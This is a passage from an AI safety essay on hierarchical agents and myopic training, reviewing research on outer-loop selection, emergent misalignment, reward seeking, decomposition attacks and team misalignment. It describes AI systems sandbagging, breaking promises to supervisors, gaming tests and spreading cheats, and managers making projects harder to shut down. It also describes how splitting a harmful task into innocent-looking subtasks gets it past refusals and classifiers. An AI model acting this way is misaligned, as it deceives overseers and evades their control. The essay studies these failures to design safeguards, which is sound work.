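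This correlation can also mislead a learner that has no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning with γ = 0 and a random move 10% of the time. If both previous moves were equally common, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating. But an agent that mostly repeats its previous move usually defects after defecting, which earns −1/2, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. This can bring its value estimates for the two moves close together. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time, with both estimates near −0.07. Cooperation also persisted in much longer runs of 50,000 steps.

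The Q-learning result depends on an unusual starting point. The environment began as if the agent had just cooperated, and the agent's memory began with one defection that had earned −1/2. Without this kind of start, the agent always learned to defect. The result therefore proves that γ = 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it is weak evidence that ordinary Q-learning often fails.

### Context swapping

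Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. The learners rotate through copies of the environment, moving to a new one after every step. If a learner cooperates, the extra point goes to whichever learner arrives next. The cooperator loses half a point and helps a rival, so cooperating no longer gives a learner an advantage in the outer loop. If there are more copies than steps between comparisons, no learner returns to a copy in time to benefit.

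Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, and none of the Q-learning runs settled into mostly cooperating. Cooperation remained higher only when populations were small and the intervals between comparisons were very short. With ten learners and a comparison after every step, it still occurred up to 20% of the time.

The remedy did not work in a simulation of news recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased that user type's interest in the topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Twenty small neural networks learned to predict the current click, and every 10 steps the outer loop replaced the least accurate ones with copies of the most accurate. The networks' accuracy improved faster than without the outer loop, but the users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster.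 The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

Among equally accurate recommenders, those with the outer loop caused more change than those without it when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. If so, testing weak workers may not show how capable ones would behave.

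Context swapping had no significant effect on these changes. Krueger and colleagues think context swapping is unsuitable here because the copies of the environment drift apart, so the best recommendations for one audience may be wrong for another. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the copies differ only in the last move. The simulation assumes that recommendations change users, so it shows that selection can speed up such changes but not how large the effect is on a real site.

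### Choosing workers by the whole system's score

Krueger and colleagues did not test hierarchies, so applying their results to managers and workers is an inference. Suppose a developer trains 16 copies of the parcel robot's leg controller on goal reward alone. All reach waypoints equally well, but some happen to use less battery. These controllers let the robot complete more deliveries, so the developer keeps one of them. The chosen worker saves energy for subtasks beyond its horizon, although its reward never covered them. A controller that happened to keep its distance from people who might switch it off could be selected in the same way.

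The strength of this effect depends on how often the developer selects and what gets copied. Choosing one of 16 controllers provides at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and the developer can choose only among differences that already exist. Ten such rounds provide up to 40 bits, and if training continues from each winner, new differences can build on old ones. Population-based training is a strong case because it copies parameters many times in one run. A developer who only tunes learning rates influences the worker's parameters much less directly. *Non-myopia stories*, a 2023 essay that collects explanations of how far-sighted behaviour could arise, describes engineers' ordinary tuning as a weak outer loop. It leaves open whether such tuning is strong enough to matter and suggests studying this empirically.

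Freezing a worker does not prevent selection on the task reward. For example, a developer might try several frozen checkpoints as subagents and keep the one with the best overall results.

Context swapping would help only if the developer also changed how it ranks workers. Suppose a different controller takes over at every waypoint. If the developer ranks controllers by their own goal reward, a controller that saves battery helps its successor but not its own ranking. If the developer ranks whole teams by completed deliveries, saving battery can still improve the team's ranking. It would be safer to choose workers by their goal reward on separate subtasks whose starting conditions don't depend on the workers' earlier actions, and to use the overall score only to choose managers. This would sacrifice some performance, as do most other ways of keeping workers narrow.

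### Myopic training and myopic reasoning

A capable worker might also reach the cooperative move by reasoning. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with a button that gives an agent +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. Xu and Hubinger want agents that reliably press it, because refusing means giving up reward now for a better outcome later, which is the kind of trade that deception requires.

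Even an agent that cares only about its present reward might refuse to press. It could reason that its predecessor thinks the same way and so probably made the same choice. If every agent presses, each one after the first gets 1 − 10 = −9, and if none does, each gets 0. The agent cannot change what its predecessor did, but it treats its own choice as evidence of what its predecessor chose. This reasoning is called superrationality.

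Uncertainty can have a similar effect. Suppose pressing instead takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000, and the agent does not know which step it is on. If it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000, it expects to lose more than the 1 point it would gain. Xu and Hubinger point out that an agent unsure whether it is still in training might behave deceptively for a related reason.

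Training does discourage such reasoning, because an agent that refuses to press gets less reward in the current episode. *Non-myopia stories* makes this point about bargains between copies, but adds that the pressure ends when training does. Nothing would correct a worker that starts to reason this way only after deployment.

Xu and Hubinger therefore write that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but does not guarantee it. They add that nobody has yet defined myopic cognition precisely. They suggest exploring a deliberately limited decision theory, under which an agent would always defect against its copies and never doubt which step it was on. The agent would also have to avoid changing itself into a different kind of agent, which is difficult because agents that cooperate with their copies can earn more reward.

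### Ngo's objections and the replies

In the 2020 post that Filan draws on, Richard Ngo argues that myopic training does not by itself prevent dangerous long-term behaviour. On long tasks, a learner trained one step at a time relies on an overseer's forecasts, as in MONA, and learning to score well on those forecasts may require the long-range planning that the short horizon was meant to avoid.

The argument has a mathematical core. Let M(s, a) be the approval that an overseer gives to action a in state s. One-step training favours the action with the highest M. Ordinary far-sighted training favours the same action if its reward is

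R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

Suppose an action has an approval of 5, the best approval available in the next state is 4, and γ = 0.9. The reward is then 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4. A far-sighted learner adds back the discounted value of the next state, 3.6, and gets 5 again. Any approval function therefore has a matching reward function that leads a far-sighted learner to the same choices. Ngo concludes that if planning helps an agent under one kind of training, it should help under the other.

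*Non-myopia stories* gives the example of an AI that adds one feature to a program per episode. A person scores each feature by guessing how many users it will attract. The AI can score well by learning to simulate user growth and choosing features that increase it. Although training only rewards performance within a single episode, the result is a system that optimises for long-term growth.

Ngo also doubts that myopic training protects overseers from manipulation. In one example, an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda in favour of AI. An overseer judging the first paragraph needs to predict the rest, and a sufficiently detailed prediction would contain the propaganda. *Open Problems with Myopia* adapts this example to describe a trade-off, in which an overseer who never sees the propaganda is harder to manipulate but worse at predicting what the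 novel will do. If overseers reject whatever they cannot assess, the AI can only take actions with obvious and immediate benefits.

Defenders of myopic training accept that it may not produce myopic reasoning, but they argue that the equivalence is weak evidence about whether a policy seeks power, since every policy, including a random one, is optimal for some reward function. They also expect errors in approval to do less damage than errors in reward. A small mistake in a reward function can make a disastrous plan the best one available, whereas an overseer would have to approve the individual steps of that plan. Ngo replies that an overseer who can recognise a bad step could also penalise it under ordinary training.

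Another response is to reward an agent for imitating what a person would do, so that nobody has to score the consequences of its actions. Xu and Hubinger think imitation might be safer than maximising approval, although the two could produce very similar behaviour.

Ngo's argument is strongest where the reward includes a forecast. The parcel robot's goal reward measures only the robot's distance from the waypoint, so planning beyond the deadline cannot increase it. But under a judge like LEAD-RL's, which rewards helpfulness to the overall question, a subagent could do better by predicting what the orchestrator will need later. In this respect, checking whether a subagent did what it was asked is safer than judging how useful its work will be.

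### What a pretrained worker brings with it

Unlike the leg controller, a language-model subagent has already been trained on a great deal of text by people who plan years ahead, and it contains knowledge of how companies, computers and AI training work. Training on subtasks adjusts this existing model, and discourages far-sighted habits only where they lower the subtask's reward.

Suppose two subagents each keep a test server running for a month. One has learned the goal "keep the server running until the end of the month", and the other has learned "keep the server running". They behave identically in training, so they earn the same reward. The difference matters only afterwards, when somebody wants to turn the server off.

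*Scheming AIs* raises the possibility that goals have no time limit by default. In Carlsmith's example, a model trained on maths problems learns the goal of solving the problem it has been given, which could in principle lead it to optimise beyond the training episode. *Non-myopia stories* adds an argument from simplicity: collecting stamps indefinitely is a simpler goal than collecting them until 11:59 pm today. Carlsmith also notes that designers can try to make training penalise such goals more heavily, for example by including subtasks where preparing for later lowers the immediate reward. This works only if the model acts on the long-term goal during those subtasks.

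Besides these arguments about what training might leave in place, there is direct evidence that models can pick up unwanted traits from harmless-looking data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment with a version of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. The researchers used it to generate sequences of numbers and removed any that contained one of 34 numbers with negative associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. A developer who trains a subagent on another model's outputs therefore cannot rule out inherited traits just by reading the data.

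Models can also infer context they weren't given, so a subagent may work out the overall task even if its instructions omit it.

### Experiments on narrow training

The insecure-code method comes from Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no explanation. The trained model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of selected questions, most of which had nothing to do with code, while the original model gave none. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or recommended that AI enslave humans. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1.

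Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters, as well as their content. A subagent that learns to do an honest subtask well is closer to the secure-code models. A subagent whose goal reward reinforces cheating is at greater risk of broad misalignment, and they cite other work in which reward hacking led to it.

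They describe the resulting behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal. Their experiment is therefore evidence that narrow training can have broad effects, but not that it creates long-term aims. It also used supervised examples, so it did not test a short optimisation horizon.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that they could use a model's internal activations on a set of questions before narrow training to predict how well-aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules, but found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. This suggests that developers should examine a model before training it as a worker, because adjusting the schedule may not keep the effects of training narrow.

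The closest evidence on reinforcement learning comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one set, graders reward completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. The difference in behaviour between the copies shows which preference the model follows.

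In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not finish its task without it. The researchers compared early and late checkpoints from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed graders reward completion | Broke the promise when it believed graders reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
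| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same trend appeared in coding style, averaged across 14 evaluations. As training went on, models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences, while their response to other authorities changed much less. Training gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to reward hack raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* reports a far smaller change in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned to reward hack less thoroughly.

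Reinforcement learning on many separate tasks can thus produce a general habit of doing what the grader rewards. A worker may therefore learn more than its subtask, but the habit is not necessarily far-sighted. A worker that seeks reward only for its current subtask still has a short horizon, while one that seeks reward for every copy of itself has a much longer one and might hide another copy's mistakes or leave it useful files. Højmark and colleagues did not compare training with short and long horizons, so their results do not show which kind of reward seeking a worker would learn from short-horizon training.

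### How to test a worker's horizon

Ordinary performance tests cannot show whether a worker is short-sighted or far-sighted, because both kinds may do equally well on every subtask. A useful test has to make the present subtask conflict with something after the deadline, as the prisoner's dilemma and the button do.

For the parcel robot, a tester could offer a slower route to the waypoint that passes a charger. The detour reduces the goal reward now but makes the next subtask easier. The tester varies how much the charge will be worth later. A short-sighted worker always takes the direct route, while a worker that reasons about the future takes the detour when the later benefit is large enough. If it will give up at most 0.3 of goal reward now for an extra 1.0 ten steps later, its effective discount factor γ is about 0.89, since γ¹⁰ = 0.3.

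A worker that developers selected for saving energy might take the detour every time, even when the charge is worthless. It would have a far-sighted habit without any far-sighted reasoning, and a tester who checked only whether the worker responds to the later benefit would miss it. The tester should also compare the worker with one that never went through selection.

A worker that takes the direct route may just not have learned the charger's value. Krueger and colleagues kept their unit tests extremely simple so that a learner could pursue any incentive its training revealed. A tester can also include a worker trained with a long horizon. If that worker takes the direct route too, the test is not detecting far-sighted behaviour.

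Language models are harder to test because they may recognise the conflict as a test and choose whatever they think the tester wants. One way around this is to change their beliefs by training them on documents. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list of research questions from the Apollo team, suggests varying whether a model believes that graders have power over its long-term goals. A model that pleases graders only as a means to such goals should change its behaviour, while one that values their approval for its own sake should not. According to the list, the team's existing results fit both explanations.

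A similar experiment could test a subagent's horizon. One copy would learn that developers delete all its files and replace it after each subtask. The other would learn that its files and weights carry over to later work. If the second copy gave up goal reward to prepare for that work and the first did not, the subagent would be far-sighted, even if its training horizon had been short.

The method still needs work, because models do not always learn what the documents are meant to teach. When the Apollo team tried to teach Kimi K2.5 that scoring too well on a benchmark would lead developers to remove its abilities, the model sometimes concluded that they had already removed them and deliberately performed as if it lacked them. A subagent might similarly misread a document about deadlines, so the tester would need to check what each copy believes before interpreting its behaviour.

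## Harms that narrow workers do not prevent

A worker that pursues only its current subgoal, and only until its deadline, can still do harm on the manager's orders or cheat on its subgoal. A team of such workers can also build something dangerous that no member was asked to check.

### Orders whose purpose the worker cannot see

Under Dayan and Hinton's rule, a worker is rewarded for obeying, whatever the result, so it has no more reason to refuse a harmful order than a useful one. Often it can't tell the two apart. The parcel robot's leg controller, for example, receives the same waypoint whether the robot is carrying a parcel or a stolen laptop.

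People have already exploited this kind of ignorance. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude as both orchestrator and subagents to attack roughly 30 organisations, and succeeded against a handful. It gave each subagent a technical task that "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation", without revealing the wider plan. The group also lied to Claude about who they were, so the case doesn't show how much splitting up the work helped by itself.

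In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) wrote 253 harmful tasks set in ordinary workplace software. They gave each task to seven AI agents, first whole and then as a series of about six subtasks, clearing the agent's memory after each subtask. Six of the agents refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks, but refused any subtask in only 6% to 17% of the split ones. The same six fully completed at most 2.8% of the whole tasks and 43% to 68% of the split ones. When an agent failed a split task, it had usually made a mistake rather than refused.

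A bonus for refusing harmful orders does little when harmful and harmless orders look alike to the worker. Suppose 1% of the orders of a certain type belong to a harmful plan. Completing a harmless order earns 1, refusing a harmful one earns b, and anything else earns 0. A worker that always complies earns 0.99 per order on average, and one that always refuses earns 0.01 × b. Training favours refusal only if b is above 99, and the worker then refuses 99 harmless orders for every harmful one. The worker needs more information to tell the orders apart, and a bigger bonus doesn't provide it.

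Delegation can increase compliance even when the original request is openly harmful. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 49 hazardous requests to six models, first directly and then through a manager that could pass instructions to a worker, which ran on the same model and saw only those instructions. DeepSeek-V3.2 fully complied with 30.6% of the direct requests, but its worker fully carried out the instructions in 77.6% of cases. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate fell from 20.4% to 4.1%, largely because the manager refused most requests.

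The managers were under extra pressure to deliver, and removing it lowered DeepSeek's rate to 46.9%, still well above the direct rate. Ying and colleagues also count an instruction as fully executed if the worker does everything it was told, even if the manager had already removed the harmful part. This matters little for DeepSeek, whose manager passed on the harmful intent in 65% of cases, but a lot for GPT-5, whose manager did so in only 2%.

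Ying and colleagues then tried two defences. A safety prompt for the worker barely helped, lowering DeepSeek's rate to 67% and leaving GPT-5's almost unchanged. Warning the manager that it would be held responsible for the worker's actions cut DeepSeek's rate to 22%, but GPT-5's rose from 37% to 53%. They think GPT-5 learned to disguise harmful orders better, though their way of counting could also explain part of the rise. Either way, the manager seems a better place for a safeguard than the worker.

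### Reading the orders before workers carry them out

The best reply to these results is that the orchestrator in a hierarchy writes out its plans. *SemaClaw* (2026), which presents a personal-assistant system, describes the interface between orchestrator and subagent as a natural-language prompt. A reviewer can read each order and block it before the subagent acts on it. This is much harder when the order is a latent vector, as in Figure's Helix, or when a single agent does not output its plan.

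However, the reviewer has to read the orders together. Three safety classifiers labelled about 97% of Kothamasu and colleagues' subtasks harmless when shown them one at a time. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) explains that a monitor can block a split task if it can group all the pieces, but otherwise stronger protection means blocking more innocent requests. A developer who runs the orchestrator has every piece in one log, so grouping them should be easier than for a provider whose attackers use many accounts.

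A reviewer who reads every order given to the workers may still miss the harm. For *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 computer tasks in which the user's request sounds harmless but carrying it out does damage, such as forwarding a document that contains passwords. Working alone, Claude 4.5 Sonnet did the damage in at least one of three attempts on 73.0% of the tasks. When a GPT-5 orchestrator gave it subtasks, it did so on 92.7%. With Claude in both roles the figure works out to about 91%, so the use of GPT-5 doesn't explain the rise. Claude also couldn't recover the user's original intent when it saw all the subtasks together. A reviewer therefore needs to see the original request and some of the files and web pages involved, as well as the orders.

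### The manager still looks far ahead

The manager still pursues the task reward over a long horizon, and it can use its workers to do so. Suppose a manager was trained on the success of month-long projects, and that pausing a project makes it less likely to succeed. The manager could tell one worker to copy the project to a second server, another to set up an automatic restart, and another to send alerts to a mailbox that nobody reads. Each subtask takes a few minutes and earns the worker full reward for meeting its assigned goal. Together, the subtasks make the system harder to stop, even though no worker resisted correction for its own sake.

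Critics of myopia have turned this into a general objection. In an online debate about Hubinger's proposals, commenters paraphrasing the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that if a system's plans reliably bring about specific, distant results, something in the system must have reasoned about those results. On this view, either the supposedly short-sighted parts were not short-sighted, or together they make up a far-sighted reasoner. In a hierarchy with a learned manager, the manager does this reasoning.

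Hubinger agreed that the most important problems need far-sighted solutions, but argued that a short-sighted system could produce them. In Hubinger's view, such a system may reason about the distant future as much as its objective requires, as long as it doesn't deceive anyone. Hubinger's example is a model that imitates the answers a trusted person would give after consulting many copies of themselves. The person thinks far ahead but has no wish to deceive. The full process would be too slow to run, so a faithful imitation would be useful.

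Hubinger also accepted that a model trained to imitate a deceptive process would be deceptive, and that a model is not necessarily safe just because it behaves like a trustworthy person in training. The reply thus depends on a trustworthy source of foresight, and Hubinger was not proposing to assemble one from many short-sighted parts. Such a source would be hard to find in an ordinary hierarchy, where the manager learned its foresight from the task return. The reply fits better if people approve each subgoal, as in the variant of MONA described earlier.

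Narrow workers do provide a bottleneck, because a manager that can act only through orders has to state its plan in pieces that people can log and block. This protection disappears if the designer also gives the manager its own tools, or if nobody reads the log.

### Cheating on the subgoal

A narrow worker maximises a measurement, and the measurement can be wrong. Dietterich's hallway robot exploits a badly worded subgoal by stepping back into the intersection it came from. A worker can also interfere with the measuring instrument. Suppose a camera estimates the parcel robot's distance to the landing, and the robot earns 1 when the estimate reaches zero. The robot can earn this reward by walking to the landing in 40 steps or by knocking the camera out of line in 2.

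At γ = 0.99, walking is worth 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67 and knocking the camera is worth 0.99² ≈ 0.98. At γ = 0.95, the values are about 0.13 and 0.90. The shorter horizon therefore raises the value of cheating from roughly 1.5 times that of walking to roughly 7 times. Short horizons remove the incentive for slow cheats, but they can make quick ones more attractive compared with honest work.

Automated tests usually measure the work of coding subagents. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train four open-weight models, mainly on whether their programs passed such a test. The test software had known weaknesses, and all four models learned to exploit them. Telling the models not to cheat delayed and reduced the cheating but didn't stop it. The researchers had deliberately exposed the models to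 information about the weaknesses, so the experiment doesn't measure how often cheating appears in ordinary training.

They then used one of the cheating models as a planner and gave its plans to coders based on 13 models that had not been through this training. When planner and coder could both revise their work after each test, every coder produced cheats on some of the problems, ranging from 2% to 41% across coders. With a planner that had not learned to cheat, the coders produced cheats on at most 1% of the problems. The coders turned the cheating planner's plans into working cheats just by following them.

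Managers can also favor workers that cheat without copying the cheating themselves. Hu and colleagues had orchestrators choose among four coders after seeing their past submissions and test results. Several orchestrators chose the cheating coder more often than an otherwise identical one that had not learned to cheat. An orchestrator that judges subagents by their goal reward will tend to give more work to those that have learned to game that reward.

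Checking the results helps considerably. Asking coders to review their own code reduced cheating for every coder tested, though most still cheated sometimes. Separate verifier models blocked most cheats, and some let almost none through when the team could respond to their rejections. But they rejected some genuine solutions. Most verifiers accepted more cheats when they could see that the code had passed the original test, so a verifier should judge the work without seeing the score that the worker may have gamed.

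### When nobody checks the whole

Workers can also carry out every subtask honestly and still build something dangerous. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 business and software tasks. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better on the business goals but worse on the ethical guidelines that Anthropic trains its models to follow. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, tended to ignore any constraint their instructions left out. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethical gap nearly disappeared in the consulting tasks and one software task, but not in the other software task. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap.

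Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one task, agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. The data make it impossible to do both, so the agents have to choose. Each team has a project manager, who splits the work, and eight coders, who each write one part.

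With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A developer therefore can't predict how safe a team will be from how its model behaves alone, or from the team's results on a different task.

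Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent tested the assembled program on real data, noticed that the program endangered patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these three things less often than single agents. Across all five models, single agents caught 24.1 points more cases than teams, but statistically adjusting for the three behaviours reduced the gap to 3.9 points, so the behaviours account for about 84% of it. In the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

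The researchers also tried several remedies. One was a safety lead, a coder who is responsible for the safety of the whole program and may change any file. Another was a safety document, which sets out the requirements for the whole system. The project manager writes it before splitting the work and shares it with every coder. The table compares these set-ups with the ordinary team on the sepsis task.

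| Set-up | Extra cases caught | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 74% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 points | 62% |

The document seems to have made each coder more cautious without leading anyone to test more. The lead restored the testing. Only the document and the lead together worked reliably across models. Even with both, Opus 4.6 teams were still 8 points behind the single agent in the news task. Reviews by colleagues did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to think about safety, and neither did telling every coder they were personally responsible. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models might respond differently.

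### Cheating that spreads between workers

Agents that build on each other's work can also copy each other's cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. Working alone, agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna broke this rule 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% broke it after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The models' parameters did not change, so blocking gradients or hiding rewards would not have prevented this.

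Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated too. Agents may learn a method that works from the record, as well as what the team tolerates. Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

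The timing of a warning made a large difference. After an honest agent pointed out the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, but 82% cheated if the record showed it as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept code only after the code passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, but Vaid did not test this.

The results vary a lot between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied one type of cheat in up to 85% of its submissions, while GPT-5.5 did so in less than 1%.

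Within one conversation, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem after seeing a cheat accepted, compared with 32% after seeing an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Hiding information by giving each subagent a new context with only the material it needs should therefore limit the spread of cheating.

### Knowing enough to object

Not knowing the overall task keeps a worker from scheming about it, but can also keep the worker from noticing that the task is harmful. In Shen and colleagues' consulting teams, the agents that raised ethical concerns were the ones with broad roles.

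Telling a subagent what its work is for does not change its reward or deadline, but a subagent that acquired far-sighted aims in earlier training would then have the information to pursue them. Giving workers the safety document is a reasonable compromise, because describing what the system must not do takes much less detail than describing the full plan.

Another option is to withhold the knowledge from most workers and concentrate it in a safety lead. The lead is then no longer a narrow worker, because it has to understand the whole product. In the experiments of Srinivasan and colleagues, it could also change any part of the product. The agents in those experiments were general-purpose models that already took patient safety into account when they worked alone. A worker trained purely on goal reward might not, so the designer would have to reward the lead for the safety of the whole system.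 The lead's horizon could still be short if training scored each inspection separately.

Knowing about a harm also does little to prevent it if others ignore the worker's objections. When agents in the consulting teams objected, their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to them. An objection needs to reach a person through a channel that the manager can't close. A worker that stops and reports the problem leaves the decision to someone else. If it instead replaces the order with its own plan, it brings back the disobedience that reward hiding was meant to remove.
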